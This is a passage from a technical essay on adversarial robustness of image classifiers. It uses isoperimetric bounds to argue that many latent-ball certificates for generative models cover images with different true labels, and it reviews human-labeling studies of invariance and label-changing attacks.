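Suppose a generator produces all ten digits equally often, and let $A$ be the codes for every digit except 3. Their share is 0.9, so $a=\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. If we expand $A$ to include every code within 0.3 of it, the larger set must contain at least $\Phi(1.58)\approx0.943$ of all codes. The additional 4.3% must be codes for 3s, since $A$ already contained all the others, and each lies within 0.3 of a code for another digit. The same argument applies to each of the ten digits, and no code is counted twice, so at least 43% of all codes lie within 0.3 of a code for a different digit.

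The table gives the smallest possible share of codes within each radius of another class, for equally common classes.

| Radius | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% | 76% |
| 1 | 68% | 89% | 96% |

With ten classes, at least half of the codes are within 0.36 of another class.

The middle column agrees with a result from Fawzi and colleagues. For ten-class image sets and a 100-dimensional latent space, they report that at least 25% of codes are no farther from another class than 0.016 times the typical code length. The formula reaches 25% at a radius of about 0.158, and dividing by the typical code length of 10 gives 0.016.

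They also give a simpler bound, $1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-\eta^2/2}$, which holds whenever no class has more than half of the codes. The full sum is better for checking robustness claims at the radii in the table, because the simpler bound gives only 24% at radius 1 and is negative below a radius of about 0.67.

### Why such short steps are enough

A step of length 1 can change the class of a code of length 10, because the code's length is spread over 100 coordinates, each typically about 1 in size, and crossing a flat boundary requires movement in only one direction. The distance to the boundary therefore doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, although the length of the code does.

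A step in a random direction is much less likely to change the class. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length 1 moves the code only about 0.1 toward or away from any given boundary. With two equally likely classes and a flat boundary, only about 3% of such steps change the class, even though 68% of codes lie within 1 of the boundary. Finding only 3s at a few random points in a latent ball is therefore weak evidence that the whole ball contains only 3s.

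### From a classifier's answers to the true label

Fawzi and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on classifiers, and their experiments measure how far a code must move before a classifier changes its answer. For three networks that read house numbers, a quarter of codes had to move at most about 0.006 times the typical code length. The theorem's upper limit is 0.016, so the networks were within a factor of three of it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the corresponding distances were 0.0025 to 0.0036. Distances in image space were roughly a tenth of the limit on both datasets, and Fawzi and colleagues think their smoothness estimate partly explains this gap.

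These experiments counted every change of answer, including any that correctly followed a change of true label.

The theorem allows $f$ to be any function from images to classes, including the true labeling. So in a balanced ten-digit generator, at least 43% of the codes are within 0.3 of a code for an image with a different true label, regardless of how people define the digits or how well any classifier has learned to distinguish them.

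Fawzi and colleagues use the image-space version to draw a similar conclusion about human vision. If a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space described natural images, then for any classification task, some small changes to those images would alter people's answers. So if people are robust to all small changes, no such generator can describe natural images. They note that the result does not yet contradict human robustness at 100 latent dimensions.

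Later evidence makes the second possibility less convincing. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using networks trained to resist pixel attacks. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. At the largest change tested, well below the typical distance between two natural images, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When the changes aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect. So people can be sensitive to small pixel changes if the changes are well chosen. If the true label is whatever people call the image, many of these are changes of true label rather than mistakes.

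Another of Fawzi and colleagues' theorems concerns two classifiers that rarely disagree, one of which can be the true labeling. Suppose the other is wrong on 5% of generated images and doesn't give any one answer too often. Then at least 73% of codes have a step of length 2 or less that changes both the true label and the classifier's answer. The theorem does not guarantee that the new answer matches the new label. But a test that counted every changed answer as a failure could find a "failure" near most codes even when the classifier is 95% accurate.

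### A ceiling on label-constant balls

Fawzi and colleagues do not discuss latent-ball certificates. The following calculation applies their bound to them, and it only takes a subtraction. If a code lies within $\eta$ of a code with a different true label, the latent ball of radius $\eta$ around it is not label-constant. The share of balls that are label-constant is therefore at most

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(a_i+\eta)-\Phi(a_i)\big]$$

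For ten equal classes, at most 57% of the balls can be label-constant at radius 0.3, 37% at radius 0.5 and 11% at radius 1. By the same formula, the radius can be at most 0.059 if at least 90% of the balls are to be label-constant, and at most 0.029 for 95%. Staying within these limits does not guarantee those percentages, because the theorem gives only the most favorable case.

If a certified ball contains images with different true labels, the classifier must mislabel at least one of them, because it assigns the same label to every image in the ball. For example, a classifier that labels every image "3" would be certified on every latent ball of any size, but at radius 1, at least 89% of those balls would contain images with different true labels.

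The same limit applies to the classifier's own answers. If it gives each of ten answers equally often on images from random codes, at most 11% of balls of radius 1 can be certified, however the classifier was trained. If someone reports that 60% of such balls are certified, either the classifier strongly favors some answers, the test didn't use random codes from an unconditional Gaussian generator, or there is a mistake. The two limits are about the same for an accurate classifier, but the certified balls need not be the label-constant ones, because the theorem limits only how many there are of each.

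### How close real generators come to the best case

The calculation assumes that every class has an equal share of the latent codes. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, found that this is nearly true of GANs. Class shares ranged from 9.2% to 10.9% for MNIST digits and from 8.3% to 11.9% for CIFAR-10. Such differences hardly matter, since the figure at radius 1 would still be 89% if five classes had 8.3% of the codes each and the other five had 11.7%.

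The shape of the regions matters more. For two classes, the bound is exact if the boundary is flat. For three or more, the sum is calculated as though a single flat boundary separated each class from all the others, which is impossible when the regions fill the whole space. *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* (Milman and Neeman, 2018) proves which arrangement is best when the number of classes is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions. This arrangement has one point per class, with all the points equally far apart, and each code belongs to the class whose point is nearest. With three classes, the boundaries meet at 120 degrees.

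This arrangement has more boundary than the sum assumes. For ten equal classes it has about 24% more, so at very small radii the true minimum is about 24% higher than the formula gives. Milman and Neeman's theorem covers only the amount of boundary, and Issenhuth and colleagues describe the problem of how many codes lie within a fixed distance of it as unsolved. The percentages in the table are therefore still valid, but somewhat too low for ten or more classes.

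Far more codes can lie close to another class when the class regions are irregular. Fawzi and colleagues calculate this for a checkerboard, in which two classes alternate between cubes with sides of length 1. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% of codes are within 0.1 of the other class, compared with 8% for a flat boundary.

Trained GANs seem closer to the best arrangement than to the checkerboard. Issenhuth and colleagues drew pairs of codes from the same class and checked whether the straight path between them stayed in that class, as it would if every region had flat sides and no dents. It did in 98.7% of cases for MNIST, and in 75.2% and 84.3% for CIFAR-10 with two generators. The labels came from a classifier that was only 80.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, so some of the apparent dents may be classification errors. Still, the table is probably a better estimate for digits than for photographs,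 where the true shares of codes near another class are likely to be higher.

### Other generators and other codes

The theorem requires a single generator, codes drawn at random from its standard Gaussian prior, and a label for every code. Fawzi and colleagues say the theorem extends easily to a uniform prior over a cube. Treating "unlabelable" as one more class gives every code a label. If 5% of the images are unlabelable and ten equal classes share the rest, the figure at radius 0.3 rises only from 43.1% to 43.8%, but some of the changes included are now between a digit and an image with no label.

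**Conditional generators.** The theorem sets no limit for an ideal conditional generator, whose latent balls are all label-constant. For a real one, the isoperimetric inequality makes occasional images of the wrong class matter more than their number suggests. If a share $e$ of the images made as 3s are not 3s, the share of codes within $\eta$ of such an image is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(e)+\eta\big)$$

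If the error share is 0.1%, at least 1.8% of codes lie within distance 1 of an error. For error shares of 1% and 5%, the minimums are 9% and 26%. The error share must be measured on random codes. The rejection rates from Song and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers can't be used, because an attack had selected the images the workers judged.

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives each class its own Gaussian latent space and applies the same inequality to the classifier's mistakes instead of the generator's. A classifier that gets at least 5% of each class wrong can be robust on at most about 75% of images if the allowed pixel change corresponds to a latent step of at least 1. A conditional generator therefore removes the limit on robustness that comes from neighboring classes, but not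 the limit that comes from the classifier's errors.

**Truncated priors.** Many users discard some codes to get better images. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* discards those where the image changes fastest, which tend to lie between classes. The discarded codes no longer serve as starting points, but they remain inside the latent balls around the kept codes. If the table gives a share $b$ of codes within the radius of another class, and a tester keeps a share $s$ of all codes, then at least $(b-1+s)/s$ of the kept codes are within that radius. For ten classes, keeping 80% of the codes lowers the share from 89% to no less than 86% at radius 1, and from 43% to no less than 29% at radius 0.3. Robustness claims that also exclude the discarded codes from each ball need a separate analysis.

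Issenhuth and colleagues train the generator on a prior that excludes the boundaries between regions. The usual truncation, which avoids codes far from the center, may instead favor codes near the boundaries. In the best arrangement of regions, all the boundaries pass through the center, so codes closer to the center tend to be closer to another class.

The codes that an encoder finds for a test set of real images need not be distributed like the prior. Codes for clearly written digits may lie mostly in the middle of each region, where larger balls can be label-constant. The theorem doesn't limit the share of label-constant balls around such codes or give the distance from any particular code to another class.

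### Balls in other norms

All of these radii are Euclidean. Some latent-space results instead use the maximum norm, which allows every coordinate of the code to change by up to $\eta$ at once. A maximum-norm ball contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius, so the ceiling on label-constant balls still holds. In $d$ dimensions, with $B_p(\eta)$ for the ball of radius $\eta$ in the $p$-norm,

$$B_2(\eta)\subseteq B_\infty(\eta)\subseteq B_2(\sqrt{d}\,\eta),\qquad B_2(\eta/\sqrt{d})\subseteq B_1(\eta)\subseteq B_2(\eta)$$

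For a ball in the 1-norm, which limits the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, the ceiling must use the smaller radius $\eta/\sqrt{d}$. In 100 dimensions, the ceiling uses a Euclidean radius of 0.1 for a 1-norm radius of 1.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that, for two classes, a much lower ceiling is not possible for a maximum-norm ball, at least without knowing more about the boundary, even though the ball is much larger than the Euclidean ball inside it. If the boundary is flat and only one coordinate decides the class, changing the other 99 coordinates has no effect.

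Nothing in particular makes generators arrange classes this way. Prescott and colleagues also give the distance from a code to a flat boundary in any norm. If the unit vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, a maximum-norm ball of radius $\eta$ reaches as far toward it as a Euclidean ball of radius $\eta\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$. In 100 dimensions, $\|w\|_1$ ranges from 1 to 10 and is about 8 for a random direction. A maximum-norm radius of 0.1 then reaches as far toward the boundary as a Euclidean radius of about 0.8. For two equal classes, this raises the share of codes close enough to change class to about 58%, from 8% with a Euclidean radius of 0.1.

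### Are the nearby changes only between ambiguous images?

An ambiguous 3 may be close to an ambiguous 5, and few people would care if a classifier gave both the same answer. If most label changes within a short radius are between such ambiguous digits, we can infer little from the ceiling about clear digits.

We should expect many images near the boundaries to be ambiguous. Suppose that clear images of two classes are at least a distance $D$ apart in image space, and that a latent step of length 1 changes the image by at most $L$. Then any latent path from a clear 3 to a clear 5 is at least $D/L$ long. Within a smaller radius, no clear 3 can become a clear 5, so every label change involves an ambiguous image. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* combines this bound with the isoperimetric inequality to show that at least a certain share of a generator's codes must produce images in between.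 With two equally common classes and $D/L=0.5$, that share is about 19%. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the images that changed fastest with the latent code included digits that resembled both a 0 and a 6.

*Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) also predicts that normalizing flows, another kind of generator, will have large areas between classes that produce unrealistic images. How odd these images look depends on the method, though. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that earlier methods for making images at class boundaries often produced images that people couldn't recognize and labeled almost at random. Adding a diffusion model produced more natural digits that could still shift people's answers.

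The theorem alone cannot settle the matter, because it uses only the size of each class. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make this objection to a family of similar bounds, which would not change if someone reassigned the labels arbitrarily. They score each image by how much people disagree with its assigned label. The score is 0 if everyone gives the assigned label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone gives the same other label. On CIFAR-10, the images that leading classifiers got wrong scored much higher than random ones. This suggests ambiguity accounts for a good part of the errors near real class boundaries.

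But the isoperimetric inequality does give a partial answer if the tester knows the share $u$ of ambiguous images. For each class, grow the region of clear images of all the other classes, which has share $q_i$. The growth can cover ambiguous codes, but they make up only $u$ of the total, and anything beyond that must be clear images of class $i$. The share of codes that give a clear image and lie within $\eta$ of a clear image of another class is therefore at least

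$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_i)+\eta\big)-q_i-u\big\}$$

In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, about 9% of the MNIST generator's images were not close to any real digit by an automatic measure, which gives a rough value for $u$. If those are the ambiguous images and the ten digits share the rest equally, at least 63% of all codes produce a clear digit and lie within distance 1 of a code that produces a different clear digit. This guaranteed share falls to 12% at radius 0.5 and to zero at radius 0.3. If a fifth of the images are ambiguous, it is 23% at radius 1 and zero at radius 0.5.

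The objection is therefore weak at radius 1 for a generator with few ambiguous images. At radius 0.3 it may be entirely right, because the 43% in the table could consist only of changes to or from ambiguous images. Whether the objection holds for a given generator depends on how many of its images people find ambiguous, which only human labels can establish.

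## Experiments that check whether the true label changed

If a formula generates an image, a program can sometimes compute the true label from the same formula, without a person looking at the image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used such images to recompute the true label after every latent attack. Under the strongest of these attacks, their classifier still classified 94.8% of images correctly. A pixel attack that is very hard to see reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

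### Curves that cross themselves

Their dataset, Squiggles, consists of 60-by-60-pixel drawings of a single curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, a latent code has 1,200 coordinates, which set the sizes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves. The generator adds up the waves:

$$\Theta_z(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{300}(a_i,b_i)\,\sin(\omega_i t+\phi_i)$$

As $t$ runs from $-2$ to 2, this point traces a curve in the plane. The values $a_i$, $b_i$ and $\omega_i$ come from a standard Gaussian, and the phase $\phi_i$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$.

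The program takes 100 points along the curve. It computes the label by joining the points with straight lines and checking whether any of the lines cross. It draws the image by scaling the points to fit the frame and making each pixel brighter the closer it is to one of them. Every step from code to pixels is differentiable, so PGD can backpropagate the classifier's loss to the code. The attack cannot use the true label to guide its search because the label calculation is not differentiable, so the program computes the label afterwards.

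This removes two problems of learned generators, because no images are malformed and the label is exact for the 100 points. But the label may not match what people see. A crossing smaller than a pixel still counts even if nobody could spot it, and the program never marks an image as unlabelable.

Kindermans and Staats trained a standard ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images without repeating any, and it was right on 98.75% of new images. The same network trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35%, so the task is harder than it looks.

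They then ran PGD in latent space at nine radii, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8. Accuracy was lowest, at 94.8%, for a radius of 0.075. The pixel attack that reduced accuracy to 12.86% had a Euclidean size of 0.15. We can't compare these two sizes directly, because one is a distance in latent space and the other a distance in pixel space. But the gap in accuracy does not come from choosing a mild latent attack, since none of the nine radii brought accuracy below 94.8%.

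Kindermans and Staats conclude that the pixel attack works mainly by leaving the manifold. To test this, they trained another network on images with Gaussian pixel noise, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, eliminating about 92% of the errors. The defense worked less well on larger images of 120 by 120 pixels, where accuracy was 88.52% with the attack doubled to keep the change per pixel the same.

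### Longer steps and easier images

The true label flipped more often as the latent attacks grew, but accuracy against the recomputed labels stopped falling at a radius of 0.075 and then recovered. Kindermans and Staats explain that a long step can make an image easier to classify. If two parts of a curve almost touch, a short step may make them barely cross, while a longer one produces an obvious loop. Because the attack raises the loss for the original label, it keeps pushing the image toward a clearer example of the new class after the label has flipped.

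Accuracy recovered at larger radii because the test scored only the image where each attack ended. A larger latent ball contains the smaller one and all of its failures, so the share of balls with at least one misclassified image cannot fall as the radius grows. The figure of 94.8% at radius 0.075 is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy at that radius and every larger one. A search that checked both the true label and the classifier's answer at every step might find more failures.

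### What a test without labels would report

Kindermans and Staats also estimated how far each code is from the nearest change in true label. They attacked the code again using the gradients of a network trained on a different family of curves, to make the search less likely to share the errors of the network under study. The estimate is the smallest of the nine radii at which the computed label changed. It can overstate the distance but not understate it, because the search may miss a closer change.

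Six percent of the ordinary images were within 0.01875 of a label change, meaning that the curves barely crossed or barely missed. Among images that the network misclassified without any attack, the share was 53%. The latent attack's errors were typically closer to the true boundary than ordinary images, but not as close as the mistakes made without an attack. Kindermans and Staats call the latent attack's errors excusable because they consider them ambiguous to people. The pixel attack's errors were about as far from the boundary as ordinary images, and the crossing was often easy to see.

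The 6% is also well above the theoretical minimum. If every coordinate were Gaussian, the isoperimetric bound would guarantee about 1.4% at this radius, so the boundary between the two classes must be far from flat.

These figures show that counting every changed answer as an error would be misleading. At radius 0.01875, a thorough search could make even a perfect classifier change its answer on at least 6% of images, and a test without labels would count all of these as errors. The perfect classifier would then look worse than the real network, which was wrong on 5.2% of images when attacked at four times that radius.

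Kindermans and Staats criticize earlier work, including work by Stutz and colleagues, for assuming that the classes lie on separate manifolds. Under this assumption the latent space contains no true boundary, so nobody can measure how far an error is from it. They point out that the assumption often fails even on MNIST, where a 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable.

### Different pictures with the same answer

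On Squiggles, the classifier mostly followed changes in the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how badly a classifier can fail to do this. They built an invertible network $F$, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards. The first few numbers, $z_s$, are the class scores. The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They took the scores from one image and the ignored numbers $\tilde z_n$ from another, and ran the network backwards:

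$$x^*=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$$

The result looks like the second image but has exactly the same class scores as the first. This held for all 1,000 class scores on ImageNet. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard ResNet-18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which doesn't push a network to use every feature of a class once a few are enough. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training set, but when they removed the pixel at test time, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong. The invertible network got 57.1% wrong. A new loss, which penalizes any class information left in $z_n$, reduced the invertible network's error to 34.7%.

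These attacks put no limit on how much the image changes, and without a limit the idea of an invariance error adds little to that of ordinary misclassification. Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary 8 as a 3. That misclassified 8 also counts as an invariance error relative to any correctly classified 3, because the digit is different but the classifier's answer is the same. Tramèr and colleagues call this a trivial attack, which is why their definition limits the size of the change.

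### Changing a digit within a pixel limit

Their algorithm looks for the smallest change that turns a digit into a different one:

1. Take all training images whose class differs from that of the starting image.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. None of this should change which digit they show.
3. Pick the transformed image closest to the starting image.
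4. Move the starting image toward it, within the limit.

If the limit is on the number of changed pixels, the algorithm also groups the changed pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters, because some changes are irrelevant to the class. A GAN scores how plausible each candidate is, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. If the limit is on the change per pixel, the algorithm blends the two images as far as the limit allows. It doesn't use the classifier under test in either case, so one set of human-labeled images can be used to test many classifiers.

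One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Labeling was reliable on ordinary digits. All the evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

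The table shows how often the label changed and how often two classifiers then gave the new label. One classifier had no defense, and the other was trained on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Change | Made by | Label changed | No defense: agrees with people | PGD-trained: agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | Algorithm | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% | 33% | 0% |
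| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% | not reported | not reported |

Only the changes of 0.3 per pixel are within the limit that the PGD-trained classifier was meant to withstand. The algorithm changed the label of only 21 images at this limit, which is a small sample. The PGD-trained classifier predicted the new label for none of them, and the undefended classifier predicted it for 7.

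At a limit of 0.4, the person with an editor changed the label more than twice as often as the algorithm did, so a low success rate for an automated attack is poor evidence that a limit preserves labels.

### A certificate compared with people's labels

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a certified defense from 2019. For 87% of MNIST test images, this classifier provably keeps the original label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4.

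On the 100 automated images at this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, an excellent result by the usual scoring. But it agreed with people on only 63% of these images (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made ones.

The label changed for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that gave every image its original label would score 63% and 12%, exactly the observed scores. The 12% therefore mainly measures how good the person was at changing digits, and any other classifier with a proof covering the same images would do just as badly. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for most of the hand-made images.

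*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this kind of robustness can arise. Its classifier first turns pixels with brightness below 0.5 black and those above 0.5 white. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. But it also removes a gray stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, which people can see, and it can make a 1 and a 4 identical.

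### The trade-off

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives it another label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Suppose $x$ is an image of a 3 and the nearest 5 is at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Shifting the 3 a few pixels sideways leaves it a 3 but may move it farther away than that 5. If we train the classifier to give one answer within a radius of at most $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the shifted 3 may lie outside the ball, where the training doesn't prevent the classifier from getting it wrong. With a larger radius, the ball includes the 5, and a classifier that answers 3 throughout the ball gets the 5 wrong.

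The second half of this argument is stronger than the first, because the larger radius forces an error, while the smaller one only permits it. The trade-off limits what we can achieve by requiring a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed radius. It does not show that every classifier must fail, since a perfect classifier would make neither error.

Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on PGD attacks of increasing size, up to 0.4 per pixel. Classifiers trained on larger attacks agreed with people less often on the label-changing images, and even training below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. Training at 0.2 gave little protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, where accuracy was only 6%, but it still made the classifier more prone to invariance errors at 0.3 and above.

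Tramèr and colleagues argue that such classifiers still do well on the test set because MNIST is too uniform to reveal their weakness. Its digits are centered and straightened, so a feature such as the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives changes of 0.4, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but classifiers trained against large attacks still did worse than an undefended one.

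### Does the argument carry over to latent distance?

The trade-off would disappear if we could measure distance in a way that respects labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any images with $\mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x_1)\neq\mathcal{O}(x_2)$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

By their Lemma 4, such a distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise. The lemma also applies to distances between the codes of an unconditional generator, because its proof does not depend on pixels.

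Euclidean distance between codes isn't aligned, because a code just inside the region of 3s is closer to some codes outside it than to most other 3s. The mismatch can be large. In Squiggles, the coordinate distributions imply that two random codes are typically about 61 apart, whether or not their labels match, yet 6% of codes have a code with the other label within 0.01875.

A conditional generator largely gets around the lemma. An ideal one always draws the class it is given, so the class inputs already label its images, and comparing those inputs gives an aligned distance. The remaining difficulty is making sure that a real generator does this.

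A latent-ball test needs only a radius within which the label stays the same, which is a weaker requirement than an aligned distance. The lemma does not rule out such a radius for any particular code. Finding the largest one for every code would be about as hard as perfect classification, since it would reveal all the boundaries. A cautious lower estimate is a less demanding goal.

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, compares images by whether a person can tell them apart rather than by distance. If a chain of images connects two classes and each image looks the same as the next, any classifier that uses both classes must give different labels to some pair of images that look the same. A continuous unconditional generator provides such chains, because we can walk from a 3 to a 5 in steps too small to see. The true label must also change between two such images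 somewhere along the chain, so even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not keep the label fixed near the boundary.

Kindermans and Staats did not train a network against latent attacks, so Squiggles does not show whether such training makes classifiers ignore real label changes, as training against pixel attacks did on MNIST.

### Labels assumed by an algorithm

An obvious remedy for invariance errors is to train on label-changing images with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023) tried this on MNIST with the algorithm from Tramèr and colleagues. They found that the algorithm does not assign labels correctly, so they asked ten people to label 500 of its images and used the most common answer for each image as its label.

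They do not report how many of the algorithm's labels people rejected. The earlier human study gives some idea, because the automated attacks changed the label of 21% to 55% of images. A rule that assumes the label always changes, or never does, will therefore mislabel many images.

Rauter and colleagues compared networks trained with the two kinds of label. Here the pixel attacks were PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, and the label-changing images were hand-made ones from the earlier study.

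| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Under pixel attacks | On label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Pixel attacks, then images with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Pixel attacks, then images with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Pixel attacks and images with people's labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

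Training with the algorithm's labels halved accuracy on the images that the extra training was meant to help with. Training with people's labels raised it but removed much of the protection against pixel attacks. Training on both kinds of image together gave the best balance but was unstable. Rauter and colleagues tested each kind of attack on only 100 images with one small network. None of the training methods did better on label-changing images than ordinary training.

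### The same check on photographs

For CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow each pixel to change by up to $8/255$, assuming that this never changes what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the 2,629 test images for which an attack at this limit had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

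By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, or 28% of what the standard benchmark counts as the network's errors. For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people gave the same new answer as the network, so the network's change of answer was arguably right. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The study had only three judges, all from the team itself. It also covered only images that the network got "wrong" by the original label. If an attack changed the true label and the network kept its old answer, the benchmark counted the answer as correct, and nobody looked at the image. Bartoldson and colleagues could therefore find tracked changes but not invariance errors.

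*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a limited set of classes, also agreed with an attacked model and picked the class the attack had targeted. This is weaker evidence, because people might have named something else if they had been free to. The note still draws the same conclusion, that a changed answer at $8/255$ isn't always a failure.

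More recent work on invariance mostly lacks human labels. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse the usual gradient attacks to make images that differ greatly from the original but that the model classifies the same way. A large pixel change doesn't imply a new true label, though, because the image may still show the same object or may no longer show anything recognizable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies the same kind of attack, points out that nobody had applied established methods for measuring human perception to such images. Until someone does, we can't tell how many of them are invariance errors.

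A classifier can also keep moderate certified accuracy after it has stopped responding to the image, because most of that accuracy can come from a single answer. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies classifiers that detect whether a face in a celebrity photograph is smiling. Its baseline method adds noise equally in all directions. With a lot of noise, certified accuracy is still about 45%, but most of it comes from faces that are not smiling, and the guarantees for smiling faces largely disappear. Noise that follows the data manifold keeps useful guarantees for both classes at larger noise levels. The comparison does not establish whether any face's true label changed.

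## What a latent-ball certificate proves, and when it asks for too much

A latent-ball certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball, but not that this answer is right for every image. If the ball contains both 3s and 5s, any classifier certified on it must get some of the images wrong, so a perfect classifier cannot be certified on that ball.

### One answer and the right answer

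For a latent ball of radius $\eta$ around a code $z_0$, the certified statement is

$$f(G(z))=f(G(z_0))\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-z_0\|\le\eta$$

We can call this the constant-answer demand. True labels do not appear in it. The right-answer demand compares each answer with the true label of the image in question:

$$f(G(z))=\mathcal{O}(G(z))\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-z_0\|\le\eta \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(G(z))\neq\bot$$

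The last condition leaves out images with no true label, for which no answer is right.

The distinction comes from theoretical work on adversarial risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, pointed out that researchers were using several definitions of a successful attack. One requires the attacker only to change the classifier's answer, while another requires the attacker to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, called the corresponding requirements on a classifier "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball".

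We can require a classifier to give every image in a latent ball the same label, or to give every image its true label. If all the images have the same true label, the two requirements are equivalent as long as the classifier is right about the image at the center. If the ball contains images with different true labels, no classifier can meet both.

To check directly that the classifier is right everywhere in the ball, a tester would need the true labels of infinitely many images. Researchers usually apply the center image's label to the whole ball instead. The standard measure, certified accuracy, is the share of test images for which the classifier is right at the center and has a certificate for the ball around it, so it uses only one true label per ball.

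### A correct certificate for a ball with two digits in it

A small example shows how a verifier can do its job perfectly and still certify mistakes. Suppose that a generator with a two-dimensional latent code $(z_1,z_2)$ draws digits that are either 3s or 5s. The first coordinate sets the brightness of the upper right stroke, $r$, and the upper left stroke, $l$. The second sets the brightness $b$ of the lower bowl, which both digits share:

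$$r=\mathrm{clip}(0.5+4z_1),\qquad l=\mathrm{clip}(0.5-4z_1),\qquad b=\mathrm{clip}(0.8+0.1z_2)$$

Here "clip" sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The true label is 3 if the right stroke is brighter and 5 if the left one is, so the true class boundary is the line $z_1=0$.

The classifier outputs "5" if the left stroke is brighter than 0.95 and "3" otherwise. It is wrong when $z_1$ lies between $-0.1125$ and 0, which happens for about 4.5% of random Gaussian codes, so its accuracy is about 95.5%.

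We ask the verifier about the ball of radius 0.2 around the code $(0.1, 0)$. It can use interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take:

1. Every code in the ball has $z_1$ between $-0.1$ and 0.3.
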